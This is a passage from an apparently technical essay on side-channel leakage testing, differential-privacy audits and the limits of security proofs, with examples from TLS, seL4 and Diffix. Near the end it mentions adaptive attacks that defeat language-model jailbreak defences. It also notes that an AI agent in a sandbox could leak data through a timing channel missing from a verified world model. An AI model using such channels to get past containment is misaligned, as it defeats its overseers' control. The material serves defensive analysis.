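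Reducing the information at its source would be a better defence than blocking individual functions. Some of the new primitives send a small job to the phone's graphics chip or AI processor and time it, which reveals how busy other apps are keeping the chip. If one such function is blocked, an attacker can look for another that uses the same chip. Xu and colleagues recommend isolating shared resources and reporting the state of the system less precisely. Adding noise partly worked. At the highest setting they describe, it cut the success rate of website identification to about 30 percent, compared with 1 percent for guessing, but it would also give legitimate apps less accurate readings.

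The researchers ran the main tests on an iPhone 13 and an iPhone 14 with old versions of iOS so that they could automate the recordings. Every test involved one of the 100 known apps or websites. On the more recent iOS 26.4.2, SCAgent identified 96.5 percent of websites and 82 percent of apps, but the app figure comes from only 100 test launches, with four training examples per app. The researchers' monitoring app passed Apple's App Store review, although they never released it. They reported the channels to Apple in January 2026.

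These experiments do not show how well the method would work on a language model server. Xu and colleagues note that other kinds of channel would need new measuring tools and new checks on what an attacker can do. A server's operator would have the advantage of letting the proposer read the source code as well as the documentation. But attackers could run the same kind of search on open-source serving programs such as vLLM, and they need to find only one channel that the operator has missed.

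### Whether a search can be complete

SCAgent stops searching when new ideas become rare, so it can stop while some channels remain unfound. With the same instructions, GPT-4o found 34 primitives before stopping and Grok 3 found 19, less than half as many as Gemini. If Grok 3 had been the only model available, its list would have looked complete. A better model might likewise find primitives missing from Gemini's list.

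A search for channels can be complete within a fixed model of a system. Kemmerer's example has eight operations and ten attributes, so an analyst can check all 80 cells of the matrix. A noninterference proof can cover request sequences of any length. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, but that is too pessimistic for a fixed model.

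No proof can establish that a model of a machine includes everything an attacker could measure on the real one, because that is a claim about physical equipment, which only tests can support. Before 2018, programmers checked constant-time code against models in which a processor ran only the instructions on the path the program took. Those checks were correct for the models, but real processors also ran other instructions, which Spectre exploited. More testing might have found Spectre sooner, but passing any number of tests could not have proved that no similar leak existed.

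The channels open to some attackers are much easier to list than those open to others. Someone listening on a network receives only packets, each with contents, a length, addresses and an arrival time. A provider can reasonably hope to list all of these, so a guarantee that packets are equal in size and sent on a fixed schedule could be strong. A customer who shares a GPU can time many different operations on it, and someone with a probe can measure any physical effect that the equipment allows. Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the shared-memory row from the matrix, no matter how many ways there were to observe shared memory.

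None of these methods can support a claim that a service "has no side channels." A provider could instead state which attacker, observations, software version and processor it examined. For example, the Microwalk test by Kirschte and colleagues supports the claim that each component of one compiled program took the same branches and used the same addresses on 100 random inputs. A software update or a different compiler could change that, so the claim should expire with each new version. The test is fully automatic, so repeating it takes little extra work.

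## Measuring how much a channel leaks

For each candidate channel, an operator needs to know whether the observation depends on the secret, how much an attacker can learn from it, and whether the leak breaks the published guarantee. These questions need different measurements. A test can show with high confidence that a chip's power draw depends on its data without showing that anyone could recover the data. A leak that looks negligible on average can still violate differential privacy.

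### Testing for any dependence on the secret

The usual test for power traces is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, describe it for chips that encrypt data. The tester doesn't try to steal the key, but checks whether the traces change with the data:

1. Record the chip's power draw while it encrypts the same input thousands of times. Mix these runs with others that use random inputs, so that slow changes such as rising temperature affect both groups equally.
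2. For each moment in the traces, calculate Welch's t-statistic,

   t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

   where x̄, s and n are the average, standard deviation and number of traces for the fixed inputs (A) and the random inputs (B).
3. Repeat this with a second, independent set of traces. The chip fails if t is above 4.5 at the same moment in both sets, or below −4.5 in both.

If a chip doesn't leak, the t-statistic has a more than 99.999 percent chance of staying between −4.5 and 4.5 at any one moment. But a trace can cover thousands of moments. Over 10,000 independent moments, the t-statistic would leave that range at least once in about 7 percent of tests. Requiring a second test to leave the range at the same moment and in the same direction reduces this chance to about one in four million.

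An unprotected smart card failed a leakage test after four minutes of measurement, with a t-statistic of 74.9. A chip with a countermeasure passed a series of related tests after three hours, with a maximum t-statistic of 3.94. The testers did not run the fixed-versus-random comparison on that chip because it could not encrypt the same input repeatedly with the same key.

The tool dudect applies the same idea to the running time of code. It counts processor cycles for two classes of input and runs a series of t-tests on the counts. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) used it on digital signature schemes submitted to NIST, taking 210,000 measurements by default, or roughly 100,000 for each class. The measurements have to be unbiased, because dudect would report any other timing difference between the classes as a leak.

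### What a passed test can miss

If the averages of the two groups differ by d standard deviations, and each group has n traces, the expected t-statistic is about

t ≈ d · √(n/2).

With d = 0.02, a test with 5,000 traces in each group gives a t of about 1, and the chip passes. With 200,000 traces in each group, t is about 6.3, and the same chip fails. A pass therefore means only that this test detected no leak with that number of traces.

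In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald make this criticism of ISO 17825, an international standard that relies on TVLA alone to judge whether common kinds of encryption resist statistical attacks on power traces. They recommend calculating in advance how many traces are needed to detect a leak of a given size. By their formula, a test with a threshold of 4.5 needs about 1.1 million traces for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. The standard specifies 10,000 or 100,000 traces, depending on the security level.

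The standard also sets the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, compared with about 0.001 percent in the original proposal. If testers applied the 5 percent risk to each of 10,000 moments, a chip with no leak would fail at about a dozen of them, even with the repeated test.

A t-test also compares only averages. Suppose a program always takes 100 microseconds for one secret, but takes either 50 or 150 for another, with equal probability. The averages are the same, so the test would miss the difference even with more measurements, but a single run of 50 microseconds reveals the secret. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) reports that dudect has a similar weakness when two bell curves have the same average but different spreads. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Gu and colleagues used to audit shared caches, compares whole distributions, so it can detect such differences.

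Tests for leaks can raise false alarms when measurements affect each other. Most tests assume that runs are independent, but one run may leave data in a cache that speeds up the next. An earlier tool reported a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that researchers could not find in the code. Dunsche and colleagues found a strong correlation between successive timings, which probably explains the report.

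With enough measurements, most tests will detect timing differences too small for anyone to exploit. Dunsche and colleagues built a tool, SILENT, that instead tests whether the difference is larger than a limit the tester chooses. They tried it on KyberSlash, a real leak of about 20 processor cycles in encryption code. SILENT did not flag the leak with a limit of 100 nanoseconds, but did with a much stricter limit of about one cycle. The right limit depends on how precisely and how often an attacker can measure, so a claim that code passed should include the limit.

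### Counting a leak in bits

Once a test has found a leak, information theory offers several ways to measure its size. If X is the secret and Y is the observation, their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left after the observation.

Min-entropy leakage measures how much the observation helps an attacker who has only one guess:

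L = log₂(chance of a correct guess after the observation / chance before it).

Channel capacity is the highest mutual information between secrets and observations that any distribution of secrets could give. It depends only on how the system turns secrets into observations, so an analyst doesn't need to know how likely each secret is.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose two programs each hold a random 64-bit key. One reveals the whole key in one run out of eight, chosen at random, and otherwise reveals nothing. The other always reveals the same 8 bits of the key.

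| Measure, for one run | Whole key, one run in eight | Always the same 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Channel capacity | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) |
| Min-entropy leakage | About 61 bits | 8 bits |

Capacity suits covert channels well because a deliberate sender can choose the signals that carry the most information. A measured transfer rate, such as the one SNPeek reports for its covert channel, is only a lower bound on capacity, since a better code might achieve a higher rate.

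Even min-entropy leakage can be low when a program seriously harms a few people. Suppose a database holds 10,000 people's answers to a sensitive yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely. A faulty program publishes the names and answers of ten people chosen at random. Each person has a 0.001 chance of being exposed, so the mutual information and the capacity are both 0.001 bits per person. An attacker's chance of correctly guessing a given person's answer rises from 50 to 50.05 percent, which is a min-entropy leakage of about 0.0014 bits. The program would satisfy a limit of 0.01 bits per person, although it fully reveals ten people's answers.

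Differential privacy detects the problem because it limits how much the probability of each event can change. If one person's answer changes from "no" to "yes", the probability that the program publishes a "yes" for that person rises from 0 to 0.001. Whatever the value of ε, differential privacy allows this increase only if δ is at least 0.001. For the same reason, δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. With 10,000 people, a δ of 0.0001 would still allow a program to publish one randomly chosen person's answer every time it ran.

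### Turning an attack into a bound on ε

A membership attack can test a differential privacy guarantee directly. Let S be the set of observations that make the attack answer "member". The probability of S is the attack's true positive rate when the record is in the data and its false positive rate when it isn't. The definition of differential privacy then gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

and rearranging this gives the audit bound,

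ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

S can be any event the auditor can observe, so the bound applies to running times as well as outputs. In the timing attack by Kirschte and colleagues, the true positive rate was 0.29 and the false positive rate was 0.002. With δ = 0, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.29/0.002), or about 5.0, while the claimed ε was 0.1.

But the false positive rate came from a single false alarm in 500 models. Auditors usually allow for chance with Clopper–Pearson intervals. For k events in N trials, *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) defines the upper limit of a 95 percent interval as the rate at which k or fewer events would have a 2.5 percent probability. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more events would have that probability. The interval runs from 0.005 to 1.1 percent for one false alarm in 500, and from about 25 to 33 percent for 145 correct detections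 in 500.

The auditor gets a safe lower bound on ε by combining the lowest plausible true positive rate with the highest plausible false positive rate. Here, that bound is about 3.1. The table shows how the estimate would narrow if larger experiments produced the same rates. Each limit holds separately with at least 95 percent confidence.

| Models per dataset | False alarms | Lower limit on ln(TPR/FPR) | Upper limit on ln(TPR/FPR) |
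|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Only the lower limit constrains ε, because a better attack could have a higher ratio. Even 3.1 is far above the claimed 0.1, so the guarantee is clearly violated.

Small counts can be much more misleading than this. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack that makes one correct detection and no false alarms. The formula then gives an infinite ε, but a single false alarm in the next few trials could reduce the bound to zero.

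The number of runs also limits the largest ε that an audit can demonstrate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that this maximum grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. With 500 models per dataset and the intervals above, an audit could prove only that ε is at least 4.9, even if its attack never made a mistake. With 100,000 models per dataset, the maximum is 10.2.

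### Audits with many training runs

Tramèr and colleagues used an audit to find a bug in a training method called backpropagation clipping, whose open-source code was supposed to guarantee ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled digit. They classified a model as trained on the extra digit if its error on that digit was below a threshold. This test gave 4,922 correct detections and 174 false alarms, enough to show with near certainty that ε was above 2.79.

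The code divided the sensitivity by the number of examples in a batch, so it added far too little noise. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99 percent confidence, and that this would have taken about eight hours on one GPU.

They chose the threshold using separate models, which they then discarded. Many other auditors try several thresholds on the same results and report the one that gives the highest bound. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues (2026) explain that this makes the bound too high, because the highest of many noisy results is partly luck. They used valid methods to recalculate the bounds from earlier audits, which made them 5 to 93 percent smaller. Without correction, the bounds exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often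 as the audits' stated confidence allowed.

One valid method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of thresholds tried. If Kirschte and colleagues had picked their threshold of 2.64 seconds from a fixed list of 500, this correction would reduce the bound from 3.1 to about 2.2, which is still far above 0.1.

### Audits with one training run

Training thousands of large language models for an audit would be impractical. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get many tests from a single model:

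1. Choose a set of test examples, called canaries, and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score for how strongly the model seems to have learned it. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.

Under differential privacy with δ = 0, an auditor can guess any one coin toss correctly with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than if each guess were independently correct with that maximum probability. For example, if an auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, ε is at least about 1.6 with 95 percent confidence.

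In a test of the method on an image classifier with a proven ε of 4, an auditor who could see the parameters throughout training obtained a lower bound of 1.8 on ε. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent.

Some of that gap is unavoidable with this kind of audit. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give three algorithms that have no finite ε but can look almost perfectly private in a one-run audit:

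- "Name and Shame" publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns one coin toss and has to guess the others blindly.
- "All or Nothing" occasionally publishes the whole dataset and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably miss the bad outcome.
- "XOR" publishes only whether the number of 1s in the data is odd or even. Someone who knows every record but one can work out the last, but the auditor has randomised all the records and so knows none of them.

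Repeated audits of the same pair of datasets would eventually expose all three. Keinan and colleagues found that the main obstacle in DP-SGD is the one XOR illustrates, since each training step mixes many examples.

Newer methods get tighter bounds from a single run. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports bounds that match the true privacy level for several common algorithms, including some with δ above zero. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tightens bounds by using the roughly bell-shaped distribution of the canaries' scores instead of turning the scores into yes-or-no guesses.

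*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes an audit of a model that somebody else has released. Because the auditor did not choose the training data by coin toss, they have to compare known training data with data from elsewhere and correct for other differences between the two. The TranScope experiments, which compared film reviews with random tokens, show how misleading an uncorrected comparison can be.

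### Why audits and proofs give different bounds

Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible event, but an audit tries only a few datasets and attacks. A successful attack gives a lower bound on ε. If the attacks fail, a better one might still succeed, so Kifer and colleagues warn that testing a system from outside cannot establish that it is private.

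A proof gives an upper bound because it covers all datasets and attacks, but it applies only if the program matches the mathematics. In the experiment by Steinke and colleagues, the true ε should lie between 1.8 and 4 if the proof and the code are both correct. If an audit gives a higher number than the proof, either the code or the proof is wrong, or the auditor observed something the proof left out.

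The timing attack on S-BDT is an example of the last case, and an auditor who examined only the trained model could have missed it. According to Erb and Fitzsimons, most frameworks for auditing differential privacy consider only inputs and outputs. The audit by Debenedetti and colleagues similarly found leakage above the stated ε because it included the deduplication step that the proof left out. An audit should therefore list the observations the attack was allowed to use, just as a guarantee should.

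### How leakage adds up

An audit of one observation says little about an attacker who can make thousands. If each observation satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and fresh, independent noise, the probability ratios multiply, so k observations can reach a total of kε. For small ε, Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010 that a lower total holds at the cost of a small extra δ′:

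ε_total = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 10,000 observations at ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, advanced composition gives a total ε of about 6.3, compared with 100 from adding the individual values. Even a very small leak per observation can therefore remove almost all of the guarantee if the attacker can repeat the observation often enough.

An attacker can average away random delays, as with noise in power traces. In the clinic example, one patient's record adds 5 milliseconds, and the random delay has a standard deviation of about 14 milliseconds. An attacker who averages about 87 repeats of the query and picks the nearer of the two possible averages will be right 95 percent of the time about whether the record is present. Those repeats bring the total timing budget to 87 × 0.5 = 43.5, which is too high for the guarantee to offer useful protection.

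Making the random part of the delay ten times as large would raise the number of queries an attacker needs to about 8,700. It would also lengthen every honest user's average wait from 150 milliseconds to about 1.5 seconds, and an automated attacker could still finish in under four hours.

Averaging works only if the noise changes each time. The clinic could store the delay for each query and reuse it when someone repeats the query, much as MammothDP reuses its random numbers after a crash. But an attacker could rephrase the question to get a new delay, for example by asking about patients over 18 when all the clinic's patients are adults.

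Another option is to release answers only at a few fixed times. If every answer arrives after exactly 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds, each delay can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Repeating the same query reveals little more, unless its running time is so close to one of these times that small variations change the delay. A hundred different queries could still reveal up to 200 bits.

The most reliable protection against averaging is to limit how many times an attacker can observe the same secret. In the test by Goodwill and colleagues, if a chip allows only a certain number of measurements with each key, the tester collects no more than that. The result depends on this limit, so if the manufacturer raises it, the tester needs to repeat the test with more measurements.

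## Why overconfident guarantees recur

When a chip passes a leakage test after 10,000 measurements, the result supports a claim only about 10,000 measurements. Summaries and sales material often omit the number, and attackers then find leaks that the testers never looked for. Researchers have traced such overstatement to the logic of security claims, simplified mathematical models, commercial incentives, weak testing and later changes to the system, but none of these explains every case.

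### What waiting can show

An attack can prove that a system is insecure, but years without one cannot prove that it is secure, because the attack may still come. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, works out what this means for two kinds of claim:

- "A random 40-character password is safe from guessing" says that a measure is sufficient. One correct guess refutes it.
- "Attackers will eventually guess any six-letter password" says that something longer is necessary. To refute it, someone would have to identify a six-letter password that nobody will ever guess. Herley had used one at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which refutes nothing.

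An attack can refute a guarantee. But Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and leaks often leave no trace. For example, a customer who times responses from a shared cache sends requests that look ordinary, and the victim never finds out. A long record without reported incidents is therefore even weaker evidence for a privacy guarantee than for the security of a bank password.

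Herley worries mainly that claims of necessity pile up, because no evidence can remove one. For example, standard advice says that every account needs its own password. With 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords, a user would have to remember 4,525 random bits, 4,000 for the passwords and about 525 for matching them to accounts. An operator who treated every published defence against leaks as essential could end up with a list that is similarly impossible to follow.

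A numerical guarantee can be tested without waiting for a real attacker. Kirschte and colleagues refuted a claim of ε = 0.1 with one experiment, because that value rules out particular error rates. WhatsApp's promise about "meaningful information" can't be refuted this way because it does not rule out any particular result. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and even mathematical theorems do. This requires whoever fixes the system to correct the claim as well.

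### Proofs about a simplified system

Cryptographers have long argued about what it means to call a system "provably secure". Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, objected that the theorems were often of limited relevance and led to misleading papers. Their later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), describes how proofs and attacks alternated in the history of TLS:

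1. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS combined encryption securely with an authentication code, a kind of checksum that detects tampering. His model omitted the padding that fills a message up to a whole number of blocks. His abstract nonetheless assured readers that practical implementations using the method were safe.
2. In 2003 Brice Canvel and three colleagues exploited the padding. They altered an encrypted message and timed its rejection, which could come sooner if the padding was wrong than if only the code was wrong. Trying up to 256 values for one byte could reveal the original byte, although noisy timings required repeated attempts.
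3. In 2006 TLS 1.1 removed most of the time difference. Its designers thought the rest was too small to exploit.
4. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton proved the new version secure under certain assumptions. They warned that the proof might not apply if an attacker could tell different errors apart.
5. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited the remaining difference, in an attack called Lucky Thirteen.

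TLS 1.3 dropped this mode of encryption in 2018. Differential privacy software went through a similar cycle when noise generators that fixed the rounding leak introduced a timing leak.

Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), in *Provable Security in the Real World*, accepted Krawczyk's mathematics but found that his model did not accurately describe how TLS works. They also warned that practitioners who treat proofs as absolute may lose faith in all of them after one attack that the model missed.

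A proof's model of a system can also be inaccurate when no side channel is involved. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a secret key and display six-digit numbers for their owner to compare. Each device sends the other a pair of coordinates, x and y. In the proof, the displayed number depended on both coordinates, but in real Bluetooth it depended only on x. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could intercept the messages and set y to zero without changing the displayed numbers. With 25 percent probability, both devices then computed a key of zero, which the attacker also knew.

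Goldreich (2006) replied to the online version of the original critique in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, arguing that the fault lies in bad definitions, not in proofs. If a definition of a secure cipher requires only that nobody can discover the key, a "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged meets it, and a proof of this would be correct but useless. Goldreich adds that schemes designed by intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, though he gives no figures.

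His diagnosis fits the TLS attacks, since a better definition would have included the timing of error messages. But he also holds that the only justifiable assumptions about attackers concern their computing power. The padding attack needed little computing power but depended on timing the error messages, so a definition must also state what the attacker can measure.

Another defence, in Rogaway's *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (2016), is that the field has moved on from inefficient designs and purely asymptotic results. That answers the complaint that proofs concern impractical schemes, but practical schemes can still leak through their implementation.

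Koblitz and Menezes consider it hopeless to capture side channels in a formal model. The best-known models assume a limit on leakage, such as an attacker learning at most half the bits of a key, and nobody can check such a limit against every possible attack on a real device. Their criticism is fair for those models but too strong as a general rule. Timing privacy, for example, covers only running time, and an operator can at least test how much one person's record changes it.

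Both sides dislike the phrase "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes want to drop it because it suggests certainty, while Goldreich thinks "provable" adds nothing to an established claim of security.

### The timing gap in seL4

The developers of the seL4 kernel proved strong theorems without overstating them. An initial proof, completed in 2009 after about 25 person-years of work, established that the kernel's code meets its specification. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, built on it to prove in 2013 that stored data cannot carry information between isolated programs. Their proof applies to the actual 8,830 lines of C code when the kernel is suitably configured. They state in the introduction that timing channels need separate measures.

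*What the Proofs Assume*, a page on the seL4 project's website, lists the assumption that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, then adds, "We know this not to be the case."

*The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) measured how fast data could leak between programs that were supposed to be isolated. A sending program overwrote a chosen amount of the processor's cache, and a receiving program counted how much memory it could access before its turn ended. On one ARM processor, this method carried 2,400 bits a second. Giving the programs separate parts of one cache and clearing other caches at each switch between programs reduced the rate to about 25 bits a second. At that rate, a 1,024-bit encryption key could still, in theory, leak in just over 40 seconds.

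Extending a guarantee to cover timing leaks is difficult. *Time Protection*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, states that complete protection is not possible on present hardware. The group's partners have designed an additional processor instruction to help. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that the group was still working to extend its proofs to timing. The group originally planned to record which memory addresses the kernel touches. Many existing proofs relied on operations that changed nothing, so adding this record caused more than 685 breakages beyond those the group had already fixed.

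Those breakages suggest that guarantees also keep omitting known channels because adding an observation to a finished proof can mean reworking much of it. The developers were open about the omission, so the danger comes from people who shorten the theorem to "mathematically proven secure".

### Who pays when a claim is wrong

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson found that most cash machine fraud came from mistakes in implementation and management, although designers had worried about criminals breaking the encryption. One large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account number. A thief could change the account number on their own card to someone else's, enter their own PIN and empty that person's account.

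Anderson blamed a lack of feedback. Airlines learn from published accident investigations, but banks kept their failures quiet. British banks also had less reason than US banks to look for errors, because they could insist that their systems did not make mistakes and leave customers to prove otherwise. US rules generally required a bank to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was responsible.

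The comparison suggests that providers would make more careful privacy claims if they had to pay for leaks. But someone whose prompt leaks through response timing has no record of it to dispute, unlike a bank customer who sees a false withdrawal on a statement. Commercial incentives also cannot explain every mistake. Volunteers and academics have made the same errors in free differential privacy libraries, and some companies have paid for outside audits and let the auditors publish unwelcome findings.

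### Diffix and the word "anonymous"

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to call their data anonymous. Diffix, a system from the German company Aircloak, let analysts query a private database and added noise to the answers. Its designers said it met the EU's standard for anonymisation, allowed unlimited queries, and added less noise than differential privacy would need.

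Diffix used "sticky" noise, which stays the same when someone repeats a query, so averaging the answers doesn't remove it. For each condition in a query, it added two noise values, each with a variance of about 1. One depended only on the condition, and the other also depended on which people matched the query. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2019) exploited the second value in *When the Signal is in the Noise*.

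Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only person in his department born on a certain date, and wants to find out whether Bob has a high salary. The attacker asks how many people in the department have high salaries, then asks how many of those people were not born on that date.

- If Bob's salary is low, both queries match the same people. The noise for the shared conditions is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Only the noise for the added condition remains, with a variance of 2.
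- If his salary is high, the second query matches one person fewer, and Diffix redraws one noise value for each shared condition. With k shared conditions, the variance of the difference is 2 + 2k.

With five shared conditions, the variance is 2 in one case and 12 in the other, so a large difference between the answers suggests a high salary. The attacker can vary the conditions to collect several such differences and combine them. This attack was 89.4 percent accurate with five known attributes on an artificial dataset that suited it. A second attack worked on at least 93 percent of the people in four real datasets, with an accuracy between 93.3 and 97.1 percent and a median of 304 queries per person.

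Aircloak invited more scrutiny than most vendors do. It had published the design and paid researchers to attack it, and it changed the system in response to their findings. Gadotti and colleagues do not insist on differential privacy, and suggest that systems without a proof should combine several defences and keep records of queries for auditors. But Diffix's designers had claimed anonymity before these attacks tested it, and customers could not tell from the label how much protection remained.

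### Defences tested against weak attacks

Developers who cannot prove a defence usually test it against known attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers. An attacker tries to change a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, usually by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the result.

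Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding a step that rounds the pixels. This stopped the standard attack from finding misleading images, even though such images were still as close to the originals as before. Athalye and colleagues replaced such steps with smooth approximations when calculating the gradient. Their attacks completely defeated six defences and partly defeated the seventh.

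Later researchers found the same problem in newer defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied, even though many of the developers had tried to test against attacks adapted to their defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model defences against harmful or hijacked requests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

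Tests of privacy defences also often report an average over everyone in the training data, which can hide severe leakage for a few people. Suppose an attack on 50,000 training examples identifies the 50 most exposed ones with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, its average true positive rate is only about 0.2 percent, which looks harmless. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr tested five defences with stronger attacks, focusing on the most vulnerable examples, and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

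None of the five defences matched a well-tuned version of DP-SGD that kept the model accurate. That version's ε was too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, so its advantage came from the practical effect of clipping and noise.

Careful tests can still support a claim. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the results reported for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images designed to mislead it. An evaluation deserves more trust if the attackers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt.

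### Speed-ups added after the analysis

A claim can also be accurate at first and become wrong after engineers make the system faster. They usually check that the faster version still gives the same answers. Standard speculative decoding and KV caches pass that check because they are designed to change only how quickly the text arrives. The usual tests don't measure that change in speed, which is the one that matters for a timing channel.

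New hardware has the same effect. Cock and colleagues found that defences that had worked well on processors a few generations old were weaker on recent ones. One defence switches between programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so that the receiving program has no clock. On recent ARM processors, the instruction counter itself created a new channel of 1,100 bits a second, though the operating system can close it by giving each program a virtual counter. Lists of known channels also go out of date, as SCAgent's discoveries on iPhones show.

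Murray and colleagues point out that a computer can recheck their seL4 proof whenever the code changes, whereas the proof for an earlier kernel, INTEGRITY-178B, covers a handwritten model of the code, which people might forget to update. But rechecking finds only problems that the proof's model can represent. If engineers moved seL4 to a chip with extra registers and forgot to make the kernel clear them between programs, the proof might still pass even though programs could communicate through those registers.

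### Guarantees about what an AI system will do

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems as well as for their secrets. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining three components:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
2. a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
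3. a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The result depends on the world model in the same way that a privacy proof depends on its list of observations. Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm to δ, and the model understates the true probability by at most η. Then

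Pr(harm in reality) ≤ δ + η.

If δ is one in a million but η is one in 10,000, the real limit is about one in 10,000. A better proof can reduce δ, but only evidence about the world can justify a value for η. After n independent trials without harm, a tester can be 95 percent confident that harm occurs in fewer than about 3/n of such trials. Supporting a limit of one in a million from trials alone would therefore take about three million harmless trials under conditions like those of real use.

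Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification cannot provide strong guarantees against the most serious risks. Proofs concern symbols, and nobody has models or data good enough to prove strong claims about, for example, how a new molecule affects the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued in their proposal that a world model can be conservative without being exact. It can allow for a range of possible outcomes, much as an engineer designs a bridge for a range of loads, and people can inspect its assumptions. This argument is convincing for a narrow task with well-understood physics, but less so for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because a model conservative enough to cover all their reactions might rule out almost every useful action.

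Leakage channels are a problem even for narrow tasks. A world model of a sandbox might include files and network connections but no clock. Engineers could then correctly prove that an AI agent in the model cannot send data out, but a real agent could still do so using Lampson's timing signal.

Proofs about ordinary software avoid many of these difficulties. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

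The proofs for a RISC-V library show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, other kinds of bugs, or running time.

### What proofs have achieved

An attack on a real system isn't always a failure of its theorem, though critics of proofs sometimes count it as one. When AlFardan and Paterson published Lucky Thirteen, they wrote that the attack did not contradict the 2011 proof. Koblitz and Menezes take this to mean that the proof doesn't apply in practice. But programmers could also learn from the theorem that they had to make every rejected message look the same to an attacker.

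Cock and colleagues found that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, still leaked information through timing on ARM processors after a supposedly constant-time fix. They did better by having the operating system delay each response until a set time, which added 10 microseconds of latency, compared with 60 for the fix.

A proof can rule out a whole class of attacks within its scope, including attacks nobody has thought of. The seL4 proof, under its stated assumptions, rules out every channel through the stored data that the specification describes. Testing cannot do this, because testers can try only some of the possible sequences of operations.

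Proving a theorem can also reveal leaks. While working on the seL4 kernel, Murray and colleagues found channels that surprised people who had worked on it for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears, so one isolated program might notice a deletion by another. They ruled this out by restricting how users may configure the kernel, and then had to prove the restriction was enough.

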